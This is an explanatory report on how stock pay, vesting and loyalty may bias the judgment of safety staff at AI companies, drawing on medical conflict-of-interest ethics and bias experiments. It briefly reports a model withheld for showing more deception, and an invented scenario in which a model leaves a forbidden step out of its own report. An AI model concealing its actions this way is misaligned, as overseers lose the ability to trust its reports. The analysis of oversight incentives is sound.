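# Stock holdings, loyalty and conflicted judgment among safety staff at AI companies

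## Conflicts of interest and the work of safety staff

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ safety staff to find, measure, reduce or advise on the dangers of those systems. Much of their pay usually comes as equity (shares or rights to shares), which gains value when the business does well out of the systems they are checking. They work among colleagues who believe in the company, and often believe in it themselves. Their contracts may limit what they can tell outsiders. These conditions raise the question of whether safety staff will object when an objection matters. The concepts for asking that question come mostly from medicine, where people have argued for decades about doctors who take money from drug makers.

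### What safety staff do, and when it matters

Some safety staff try to make a model misbehave before outsiders do, which the industry calls red-teaming. Others measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, build the filters and monitors that block such uses, or write the reports that accompany a launch. One employee can handle a good deal of this work. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, spent three and a half years there, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The framework sets out how OpenAI judges whether a model is too risky to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

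Safety staff are hard to define as a group. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI systems, gives extra protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which comes close to a legal definition. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this phrase could be read broadly to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly to include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. The law mostly does not cover contractors, though companies often hire them for red-teaming and safety tests.

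Much of this work is routine, and nobody minds the results. The pressures on staff matter when an objection from inside could change a company's decision. The four main decisions of this kind are whether to train, release, pause or report.

Model releases are the most visible decisions that safety staff influence, because launches are public and have a date. Internal findings can stop a launch. In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests. Voice of Sikkim reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on tests of alignment (whether a system acts on the goals its makers intend) and had shown more deception.

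Pausing a training run, the long computation that produces a model, is expensive. Brookings' *Researchers United?* estimates that a run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company pauses training or holds back models "when we need to slow down", but someone still has to say when that is.

Relaxing a safeguard attracts less notice. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous chemistry questions also blocks some harmless ones, customers complain, and someone proposes to loosen it. OpenAI follows what it calls iterative deployment, which Robinson describes as releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the protections. Under this method, staff adjust safeguards all the time, and they can loosen them as well as strengthen them.

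Safety staff may also consider telling someone outside the company, such as a regulator, an auditor or a journalist. The company itself must make some of these reports. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and someone at the company has to decide whether an event qualifies as one.

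### What a conflict of interest is

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, from a National Academies committee on doctors and industry, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. Much of medicine uses this definition. The primary interest is what the judgment is meant to serve, such as a patient's welfare, the integrity of a trial or, for safety staff, the safety of the public. The secondary interest is anything else the person stands to gain or protect. Besides money, the committee lists professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends and colleagues. Most of these are decent things to want. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and to regulate fairly, but the committee adds that money does not necessarily corrupt judgment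 more than the other interests do.

The definition requires only a risk of undue influence, so a conflict exists as soon as circumstances create that risk, whether or not the secondary interest ever sways anyone. Saying that a safety researcher who owns company stock has a conflict of interest therefore describes her position and does not accuse her of wrongdoing. Physicians have still often taken offence at the phrase, and some institutions have switched to softer wording such as "relationships with industry", which in the committee's view hides the danger. Influence can also work without the person's awareness, so a sincere assurance that the money makes no difference is weak evidence that it doesn't.

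*The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an account of how one set of treatment advice went wrong, repeats the committee's test, under which the risk from a conflict of interest grows with the value of the secondary interest, the extent of the tie to the company, and the professional's discretion. *Position statement on the role of healthcare professionals, patient organizations and industry*, which concerns European medical networks, singles out shares and share options in a drug company as a great risk, because a good trial result may directly benefit the person who helps to produce it. The risk is high on all three counts for safety staff with company stock, because the stake can be large, the tie is a full-time job, and the evidence they judge leaves plenty of room for discretion.

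The medical definition fits AI companies imperfectly in one respect, because a doctor's duty to the patient comes with the profession, while safety staff have no licensing board. A manager could argue that they owe their judgment to the company that hired them. Pharmacists in retail chains may be a closer parallel than hospital doctors, and *The juggling act of pharmacists in Sweden* counts obligations to an employer among the interests that can conflict with a patient's. On the manager's view, a safety employee has two duties, a situation the National Academies' committee treats separately as a conflict of obligation. Its example is a doctor who must choose between a patient's confidentiality and protecting a person whom the patient might infect. The counterargument is that AI companies publish safety reports and frameworks so that outsiders will rely on them, and whoever invites that reliance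 owes the outsiders an honest judgment. This seems right for the question of whether a model is safe to release, but it is less decisive for trade secrets, where an employee does owe the company something.

### The four steps of an objection

An objection can change a decision only if somebody notices a problem, concludes that it is serious, says so, and persists when managers overrule them. It can fail at any of these steps, and different pressures affect different steps.

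A company plans to release a model on Friday. On Tuesday, a tester checks whether the model reports its own work honestly. In 6 of 200 trials, the model's report leaves out a step it took that its instructions forbade. The previous model did this in 2 of 200 trials. If both models did this at the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large a little more than a quarter of the time. Running enough further trials to tell whether the difference is real would take until the following week.

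A safety researcher may never notice what her honesty test misses. If the test counts only outright false statements, omissions pass as honest and the summary shows a clean score. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) raises the possibility that companies will design safety tests that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass, and suggests paying third parties to develop tests instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "structural conflict of interest" at the developers, including pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

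The main threat to noticing problems is a shared outlook. Its stronger form is cognitive capture, in which staff come to see questions as the company sees them, without bribery, threats or anyone planning it. The term "capture" comes from the study of regulators who end up serving the industry they regulate. A tester who has absorbed the view that each model is safer than the last will not think of looking for omissions. In a passage in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, Robinson attributes a similar outlook to OpenAI, saying its approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He is one critic who was leaving the company, and OpenAI answers that it keeps its models within what it can safely manage.

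Suppose the tester notices that the model hid its conduct in six of 200 trials. These may be noise, or the wording of the instructions may have confused the model. Any competent tester would consider these explanations, and they are good reasons for calm, but it also matters how hard she looks for reasons to be concerned. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence, usually without noticing, so that it favours the conclusion one would like. Kunda (1990) proposed in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people's wishes affect how they search for, construct and evaluate beliefs, but that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a seemingly reasonable justification for it. The tester could not plausibly explain away 150 such trials, but noise or confusing instructions would seem a reasonable explanation for six.

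Money matters most when a tester judges how serious a fault is, because releasing the model on schedule may raise the value of her shares and a delay may lower it. The experiments on whether a financial stake changes judgment need a separate discussion. A shared outlook can affect the same judgment even if the tester isn't hoping that the model turns out to be safe, because she uses the company's sense of what counts as a serious fault. Selling her shares would weaken any such hope but would not change her outlook.

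By Wednesday evening she thinks the result is serious, but her whole case is six trials. The launch team has been working for three months and includes two of her friends, so loyalty may discourage her from raising it. She can put the finding in an appendix or wait for a colleague to bring it up without feeling that she is hiding anything. Contracts can also discourage staff from speaking, chiefly to outsiders. A confidentiality agreement (a promise not to reveal the company's private information) or a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise it) can make talking to a journalist a legal risk. California now limits such contracts. By statute, a developer may not use a contract or policy to stop covered staff from taking well-founded concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*, 2025).

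On Thursday she tells her manager, who listens, disagrees and keeps the date. She can now give way, appeal to someone above him, refuse to sign, resign, or take her concern outside the company. Resigning may mean giving up equity, which normally becomes the employee's own in stages, a process called vesting. People who leave early lose the rest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the whole industry, left after four months, two months before his stock would have begun to vest, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Somebody else in his place might have found a reason to wait until then, and the delay would have gone unreported.

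Persisting can also fail for reasons that have little to do with pay. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, wrote on leaving that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He did not specify why he was leaving, so this is weak evidence for any particular pressure.

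All of this assumes that the company employs a tester with doubts, which depends on who it has hired and who has left. Brookings mentions an urge at some AI companies to hire only "true believers". If the person most inclined to worry about six omissions resigned in the spring, her successor may feel no pressure all week.

### The case that insiders judge well

The people who build and test these systems know them better than anyone else. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most advanced AI, assumes that developers are best placed to innovate on safety because they employ many of the world's leading safety researchers. It also assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is compatible with the first assumption. The Institute for Law & AI expects better-informed reports from staff who handle critical incidents. In the invented case,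 an outside reviewer who saw the same six omissions might not know that last month's version of the test had a bug, or that such omissions tend to come before something worse.

Knowledge helps staff at the first two steps, but whether they then speak and persist depends on what they care about and how much power they have. The Brookings essay is the most optimistic on this point. Its writer, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade and so has a stake of his own, argues that technical staff have less incentive than executives to maximise the stock price at all costs, and may be more willing to make sacrifices for their values. They are also so scarce that losing many of them would badly hurt a company. He points to employees who have resisted military contracts, asked the US securities regulator to investigate their own company and demanded protection for whistleblowers.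 He also cites the staff whose threat to quit together led their board to bring back the chief executive it had fired, though they used their power to support their boss. He concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release.

Many safety staff entered the field because the technology frightens them. Coxon wrote that those building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within the decade, and that belief is a stronger motive for getting the answer right than any share price. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that after Coxon resigned, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. People silenced by stock or loyalty would hardly have done so. Still, it is probably easier to give a general warning about an industry than to tell a particular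 team that its launch should wait.

Owning stock can also give staff some reason to be careful about releasing a model, because a disaster would hurt the share price. But this incentive covers only harms that affect the company. Harm that nobody can trace to the model would not lower the price, and in the worst case, the one Coxon has in mind, there would be no stock market left.

Finally, a person can hold stock and judge well. Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, while accusing it of recklessness. When a Stanford professor asked whether this hurt his credibility, he called the stake "blood money" and said that he liked money; days later he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports. The shares had not kept him quiet, and a warning that runs against the speaker's own holdings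 arguably deserves more belief for it. (He had already left OpenAI, though, and his job there was training models, not testing them for danger.)

The National Academies committee considered the objection, which doctors also make, that people should be judged by their decisions and not their holdings. It answered that most people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it was sound, that those who can may manage it only after the damage is done, and that many decisions are close calls, where acceptance depends on whether others have reason to trust the person who made them. People outside an AI company are even less able than patients to judge the decisions that affect them. On Friday they see a launch and a safety report, and whether the report includes the six omissions depends on the tester and her manager.

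## How AI companies pay in stock and what staff stand to lose

The tester who found six omissions probably owns a small part of the company that wants to launch on Friday. How much she could lose by objecting depends on how much stock she holds, how much of it she would forfeit by leaving, and when she can sell the rest. Her employer sets those terms, and employees' holdings at the leading AI companies are now very large. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and at the listing price its roughly 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in equity.

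Safety jobs come with equity, as other jobs do. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior role focused on AI risk, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*.

### From grant to sale

Companies usually grant equity as part of the job offer, in two main forms. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. If that price is $10 and the share is now worth $50, the option is worth $40. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give the employee a share, at no charge, once she has met certain conditions. An option loses its value if the share price drops below the exercise price, while an RSU is worth something as long as the share is.

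Employees earn a stock grant by staying at the company. Many technology companies spread vesting over four years with a one-year cliff, and SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* uses the example of a 20,000-share grant on those terms. Someone who leaves after 11 months gets nothing. An employee who stays would own 5,000 shares after one year, 10,000 after two and all of them after four. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received a similar grant in 2024 of 14 million options at an exercise price of $1.30. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three. At the end of 2025 he could exercise about 5.8 million, and the other 8.2 million had not vested, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). If he had resigned that day, he would normally have lost nearly three-fifths of the grant.

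Staff at a private company cannot easily sell even their vested shares, because there is no public market for them. Exercising options also takes cash, for the shares and often for the tax. Companies therefore arrange occasional sales, and decide who may sell and how much. In a buyback the company buys shares from its staff, and in a tender offer the company or outside investors offer a set price for a limited time. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell back up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

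Once a company lists on the stock market, its shares trade daily, but insiders normally can't sell until a lock-up ends, often after three to six months. According to Financial Express, lock-ups stop insiders from selling large numbers of shares right after the listing and pushing the price down. After the lock-up, staff can sell, though sales are usually banned during certain periods.

### Terms at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

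Most public detail about Anthropic's terms comes from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Most of Anthropic's RSUs vest over four years of service, and they also carried a second condition that the company could meet only by going public. NDTV Profit reports from the filing that Anthropic had booked no expense for these units by the end of June, because it did not yet consider a listing probable. Until November, then, a safety researcher paid in RSUs could meet the service requirement and still own no shares. She therefore had a personal interest in the listing going ahead as well as in the share price, and bad news about a model could have threatened both.

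Vesting cliffs at Anthropic seem to vary by grant. Rao's was a year, while Jacob Coxon's was about six months, and he resigned before reaching it.

Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading. They can sell up to another 35 per cent after the company publishes its results early in 2027. After that, most must use a 10b5-1 plan, named after a US rule on insider trading, in which they commit in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of sale. The regulator requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic makes many employees wait 60. Staff can set up a plan only in a five-day window around quarterly results, an adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider, as reported by Mint. Companies usually require these plans only of senior executives. Anthropic requires them more widely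 to reduce the risk of insider trading and to let executives talk more openly with staff.

These plans matter more for safety staff than for most employees, because a bad test result can move the share price. A tester who finds a dangerous fault cannot sell her shares the next day. This removes the temptation to sell before the price falls, but it also means she takes the loss if her report lowers the price. The plans also delay anyone who wants to sell to end their conflict of interest. The seven founders must wait longer, generally until the company reports its third quarter of 2027 or a year has passed, though they may transfer up to 29 per cent of their covered shares earlier.

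OpenAI is still private. It filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that it will not go public this year. It has no single published vesting schedule, and SmartAsset advises its employees to check their own documents. One change is on record. In late 2025 OpenAI told staff that it would drop a rule under which they had to work there for six months before any equity vested, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Rivals were then offering enormous pay packages, so the aim was presumably to win recruits. A side effect is that a new employee who falls out with her manager in the third month no longer leaves with nothing. She still loses whatever has not vested. (OpenAI's exit papers at one time put even vested equity at risk,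 which is a matter of contract more than of vesting.)

OpenAI's staff have depended on tender offers and buybacks to turn their shares into cash. They sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. In 2026 OpenAI itself bought back roughly $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. The October sale was open only to people who had held their shares for two years. About 600 took part, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, which leaves an average of some $8.3 million for the others, as 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) reports. Anthropic's private sales also ran to billions of dollars but were smaller than OpenAI's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO,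 Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Staff at the two companies had cashed out US$14 billion as of June, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

Google DeepMind's staff hold stock in Alphabet, Google's parent, which has been publicly traded since 2004, so they don't have to wait for a tender offer or a listing to sell. Alphabet reports stock pay for the whole group, so outsiders know much less about what DeepMind's safety staff hold than about what Anthropic's hold. The main difference is that Alphabet's share price depends less on any one AI system, because the company also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing. A two-month delay to a Gemini model should therefore move its shares less than a similar delay would move Anthropic's. DeepMind staff also have a small stake in a competitor, since the listing was set to make Alphabet Anthropic's largest shareholder.

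### How much Anthropic's staff hold

The $232 billion estimate comes from share counts in Anthropic's filings. Staff held 1.77 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than a billion RSUs. At the listing price of $83, an average option is worth about $80, so the options are worth roughly $142 billion in total and the RSUs account for the rest. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) divides the total by the headcount and gets nearly $44 million per employee. These figures exclude the seven founders, who each hold 230 to 240 million shares, worth $19 billion to $20 billion at the same price.

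The $44 million is a mean, and hardly anyone at the company may hold that amount. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million, as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. If those estimates are right, the median employee holds not much more than $10 million, about a quarter of the mean. Another firm, Sacra, estimates that only 2,800 current and former staff have at least $1 million, but it counts only vested equity, before tax, and assumes a somewhat lower valuation for the company. Both firms rely on models because the filing does not disclose individual holdings.

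How much stock employees hold depends more on when they joined than on their rank. Anthropic's valuation rose from under $20 billion to $965 billion in about two years. Options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, said that early employees in very junior roles should do better than people who joined in very senior roles just before the listing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Administrative staff received stock too. A junior tester hired in 2022 may therefore own far more stock than the experienced scientist who joined last spring to run her team.

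Much of this wealth still depends on staff staying. At the end of September option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, a lower figure than the one above because it assumes a share price nearer $70. About $73 billion of that had vested, leaving nearly two-fifths unearned. Staff had earned a smaller share of their RSUs. If the company had listed at the end of June, it would have booked $2.9 billion of expense for RSU service already performed, with $23.7 billion still to come. Anthropic grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five of its staff had been there for less than two years. On an even four-year schedule, they had earned less than half of their first grant.

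That $23.7 billion, plus $3.1 billion for other awards, makes up the $26.8 billion of unrecognised stock compensation in the prospectus. This accounting figure is far smaller than $232 billion because accounting rules generally value an award on the day it is granted, and most of these grants date from when the shares were worth a fraction of $83. The figure shows what the company will charge against its profits over the coming years. An employee's loss from leaving depends on today's price, so the accounting figure greatly understates it.

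OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people. Adjusted for inflation, that average is more than seven times what Google disclosed for 2003, the year before it went public. OpenAI's figure is an accounting cost for a single year, while Anthropic's $44 million is the market value of all the stock staff have accumulated, so comparing them doesn't show which company's safety staff have more at stake.

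### What an objection could cost

An employee who objects can lose money in two ways. Her objection may succeed and lower the share price, or it may cost her the job and the equity she has not yet earned. A simple formula adds the two together:

cost = E × d × p + U × q

Here E is the value of all her holdings, vested or not, p is the chance that her objection succeeds, and d is the fraction by which the share price falls if it does. U is the unvested part of her holdings, and q is the chance that she loses her job for objecting.

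Suppose a safety researcher holds $10 million in company stock, of which $4 million has not vested. She thinks a delay would cut the share price by 10 per cent, her objection has a 5 per cent chance of causing one, and objecting carries a 10 per cent risk of losing her job. Her expected loss from the lower share price is $10 million × 0.10 × 0.05, or $50,000. Her expected loss from forfeiting unvested stock is $4 million × 0.10, or $400,000. The risk of losing her job therefore accounts for eight-ninths of her total expected loss of $450,000.

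Suppose instead that she alone decides whether the model is released. If she says no, the launch stops, so p is 1 and the share-price loss becomes $1 million. Her holdings and risk of dismissal are the same, but she now stands to lose more from the fall in share price than from forfeiture. With these numbers, the two losses are equal when p is 40 per cent.

All of these numbers are illustrative, including those in the table, which keeps d and q at 10 per cent throughout.

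| Invented employee | Holdings (E) | Unvested (U) | Chance of success (p) | Loss through share price | Loss through forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hire | $2m | $2m | 5% | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Researcher in the example | $10m | $4m | 5% | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Early hire | $100m | $10m | 5% | $500,000 | $1m |
| Person who decides alone | $10m | $4m | 100% | $1m | $400,000 |

The recent hire has by far the least money at stake, but forfeiture makes up 95 per cent of her expected loss, and she could lose her whole holding if she leaves. For most junior safety staff, the concern should therefore be their unvested grants and whoever can dismiss them. The share price matters most for people who make the final decision. At the top, each of Anthropic's founders now holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, so a 10 per cent fall in the share price costs each of them over $2 billion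 on paper, or over $400 million excluding the four-fifths of their equity that they have pledged to give away.

The assumed 10 per cent fall is probably too high for a short delay to one model, and certainly too high for Alphabet. With a 1 per cent fall, the researcher's share-price loss shrinks to $5,000, and almost all of the potential loss comes from forfeiture. Ordinary trading can also move the price by more than that. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and closed at $97.17, a drop of about 13 per cent, in a broad market sell-off. A tester who can't sell for months has little reason to care about a dip that will have reversed by then.

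The risk of dismissal is harder to estimate, since employers rarely name an objection as the reason for letting someone go. The formula probably overstates what dismissal costs, because another company may well offer a good safety researcher a new grant. However, a grant at today's price would not easily replace options at $1.30 or $2.38. A manager can also penalize an objection without dismissing anyone, by giving a smaller grant the next year. The formula leaves that out, along with promotions and the goodwill of colleagues.

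The formula also measures only the size of an incentive. Experiments are needed to show whether people respond to it and whether they notice when they do. The incentive could influence a tester who never does this calculation.

### Does stock make staff careful?

Stock can also give staff a reason to be careful, since a disaster would lower its price. Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its safeguards may prove inadequate and that people may get around its restrictions. The staged sales strengthen the incentive to be careful, because someone who must hold her shares for a year or more will still own them when a fault comes to light. This incentive is real for moderate harms that people can trace to the company, such as a costly breach followed by lawsuits.

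But the incentive to avoid a disaster is weak next to the incentive to launch on time. If launching on schedule avoids a 10 per cent fall in the share price, and a disaster would halve it, the researcher with $10 million in stock gains financially from waiting only if the chance of disaster is above 20 per cent. Even if a disaster would wipe out the company, and a delay were certain to prevent it, the chance would have to exceed 10 per cent. If a delay lowered the price by only 1 per cent, the threshold for a disaster that halved it would still be 2 per cent. Few members of the public would accept a 2 per cent chance of a serious catastrophe to keep a launch on schedule.

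Shareholders also can't lose more than the full value of their shares. A disaster that did a hundred times more damage than the company is worth would cost them no more than one that bankrupted it, and the rest of the harm would fall on other people. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if Anthropic's AI kills everyone, its stock and its bonds perform identically, so stock is no hedge against a catastrophe that makes all wealth worthless. A shareholder has reason to prevent such a catastrophe because she and everyone she knows would die, but a colleague who owns no shares has an equally good reason.

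Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School expects the market to push the other way. He told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if staff make safety decisions that hurt the bottom line, the stock price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and that a stronger financial position only strengthens its resolve. He has a point about the company, which raised $81.3 billion from the listing and can afford to wait. But his statement doesn't address the worry about individual staff, whose own wealth now moves with a public share price.

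### Does wealth free people to speak?

A researcher whose shares have vested can no longer lose them by resigning, and if she has sold them she can live without the salary. 36氪 points out that founders have traditionally resisted large share sales by staff before a company goes public, because people who no longer need the money may work less hard. OpenAI allowed such sales, partly to keep rivals from poaching its staff. The 600 or so employees who sold shares in October 2025 presumably now have less fear of being fired.

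Vesting alone removes only part of the pressure. An employee cannot forfeit vested shares, but while she keeps them, she still loses money if her objection lowers the share price. Only selling the shares or giving them away removes both risks. For someone who decides alone, the share price is the larger problem, and vesting does not reduce it. New grants also replace unvested shares as old grants vest. The rules favour long service, so the people with the most freedom to object are those who have already spent years at the company and chosen to stay.

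Paper wealth can even increase what staff risk by speaking out. Free Press Journal's *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* relays a New York Times report that some Anthropic employees bought homes months before the listing, using their expected shares as financial backing. An employee with a new mortgage that depends on the share price has more to lose from a bad month than the formula allows for.

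Retention figures are only suggestive. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports Benson's statement that Anthropic had seen very little attrition and that its staff understood what they could give up by leaving. But TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes 2025 research by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that 80 per cent of people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, against 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 67 per cent at OpenAI. DeepMind's staff could sell their vested stock on any trading day and stayed almost as often, so locked-up wealth can't be the whole explanation. Amodei says people stay because they believe in the mission. If he is right, a safety researcher who sold all her shares could still find it hard to tell her team that a launch should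 wait.

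## Evidence that a financial stake changes judgment

A tester's stake in the company could affect her in two ways. She might see the six omissions clearly but keep quiet to protect her shares, or owning the shares might make the omissions seem less serious to her. Psychologists have studied how a stake changes what people see, mostly in laboratories and with small sums. Accounting researchers have searched company records for employees who kept quiet. The sums there are real, but other explanations are hard to rule out.

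### Learning your side before reading the file

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants material from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist had sued a car driver for $100,000 after an accident. They randomly assigned one person in each pair to play the motorcyclist and the other to play the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that the other had read them too. A Texas judge had decided on an award after seeing the same material. Before trying to negotiate a settlement, each participant privately predicted the judge's award and could earn a small bonus for a close prediction.

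Half of the pairs learned their sides before reading the file, and half afterwards. The motorcyclists' predictions were on average about $18,600 higher than the drivers' when people knew their sides first, and about $6,900 higher when they learned them after reading. Pairs who knew their sides first also failed to settle more often, in 28 per cent of cases compared with 6 per cent.

The file and the bonus were the same for everyone, so the extra gap must have come from how people read the file. Someone who knows which outcome would benefit her gives more weight to the testimony that helps her and doubts the rest more, so she sincerely expects a different award than she otherwise would. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) reviewed this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and concluded that the bias results from selective evaluation of information. They also found signs of it outside the laboratory,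 in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

Before she runs the first trial, a safety tester knows whose model it is and when it is due to launch. In that respect she is like the pairs with the larger gap. But the two sides' predictions moved much closer together when Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) had participants list the weak points of their own case.

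*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon, Stenstrom and Read in which participants investigated a case of cheating at a university, some on behalf of the university and some on behalf of the student. All of them were told to be fair and objective, which makes their role closer to safety work than an advocate's role in a lawsuit is. Their judgments still leaned towards the side they were working for. Legal training doesn't seem to remove this tendency. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier research in which lawyers and law students representing a client were, on average, overconfident and self-serving in what they thought fair.

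### Paying people to be accurate

The evidence so far does not separate the effect of money from the effect of taking a side. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate the two, first with professionals. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five invented accounting problems that the rules did not clearly resolve. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor. If the client made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in about 4 of every 100 such experiments. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but the difference was not statistically significant.

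An eight-point gap is modest, but very little produced it. Nobody stood to gain a cent from either answer, and the client was a sentence on a questionnaire. The auditors also had reason to be on guard. All had recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that had audited Enron, after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed carried the title "Auditor independence and bias". Neither age nor years of experience affected the results. (Nine of the 139 asked the researchers to leave their answers out.)

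To see whether money would add to the effect, the researchers recruited 112 members of the public, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each side. Everyone read the same packet about a company called E-Settle. The advisers first made a report that both the buyer and the seller saw. Then each adviser wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as possible and offered an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the value set by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

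Some advisers received a flat $9, some received a payment that rose with their client's success, by 50 cents for each $1 million on the price, and the rest could receive up to $10 of "future business" from the client. The kind of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Advisers on a flat fee had no financial stake in the price and could earn more by being accurate, but they still leaned towards their client.

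This result counts against the view that stock is the main source of bias. If working for someone biases judgment without any payment, a tester who sold all her shares could still be biased because she would still work for the company. But the experiment was a weak test of money's effect. It had 56 advisers spread over six combinations of side and pay, about nine in each, so it could have detected only a large effect, and the sums were tiny. Every adviser also already had a client, so the experiment tested whether money adds to the bias from having a client and could not show how money affects someone with no side.

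Moore and colleagues suggest a reason why money might bias judgment less than loyalty does. A person who argues a case for pay can tell herself that she did it for the money, and keep her existing beliefs. If she argues it out of loyalty, she doesn't have that explanation, so the easiest way to feel consistent is to believe what she said. If they are right, safety staff who see themselves as working for a mission could be more prone to this bias than colleagues who admit that they came for the stock. The experiments don't test this directly.

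The advisers accepted that their role had influenced their valuations, but they misjudged by how much. The buyers' advisers estimated the effect at $0.13 million, when their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors'. In a follow-up with another 112 people, 57 per cent of advisers bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25 per cent were right. So a safety researcher who says she has corrected for the influence of her stock has probably not corrected enough.

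The advisers may have given private valuations they didn't believe, to stay consistent with the report they had just made on their client's behalf. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals would feel even more pressure to be consistent. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with the auditors, who had made no earlier statement to defend, though the effect there was much smaller.

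### How small accommodations accumulate

Each of these experiments tests a single judgment in one session, while safety staff judge a series of models over several years. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose a theory of how conflicts of interest affect judgment over longer periods, which they call moral seduction. They wanted to explain how Arthur Andersen could have approved Enron's accounts. Economists had mostly modelled the auditor as choosing between an honest audit and collusion with the client. According to the moral seduction theory, most auditors never face that choice, because the pressures on them build up gradually without their noticing.

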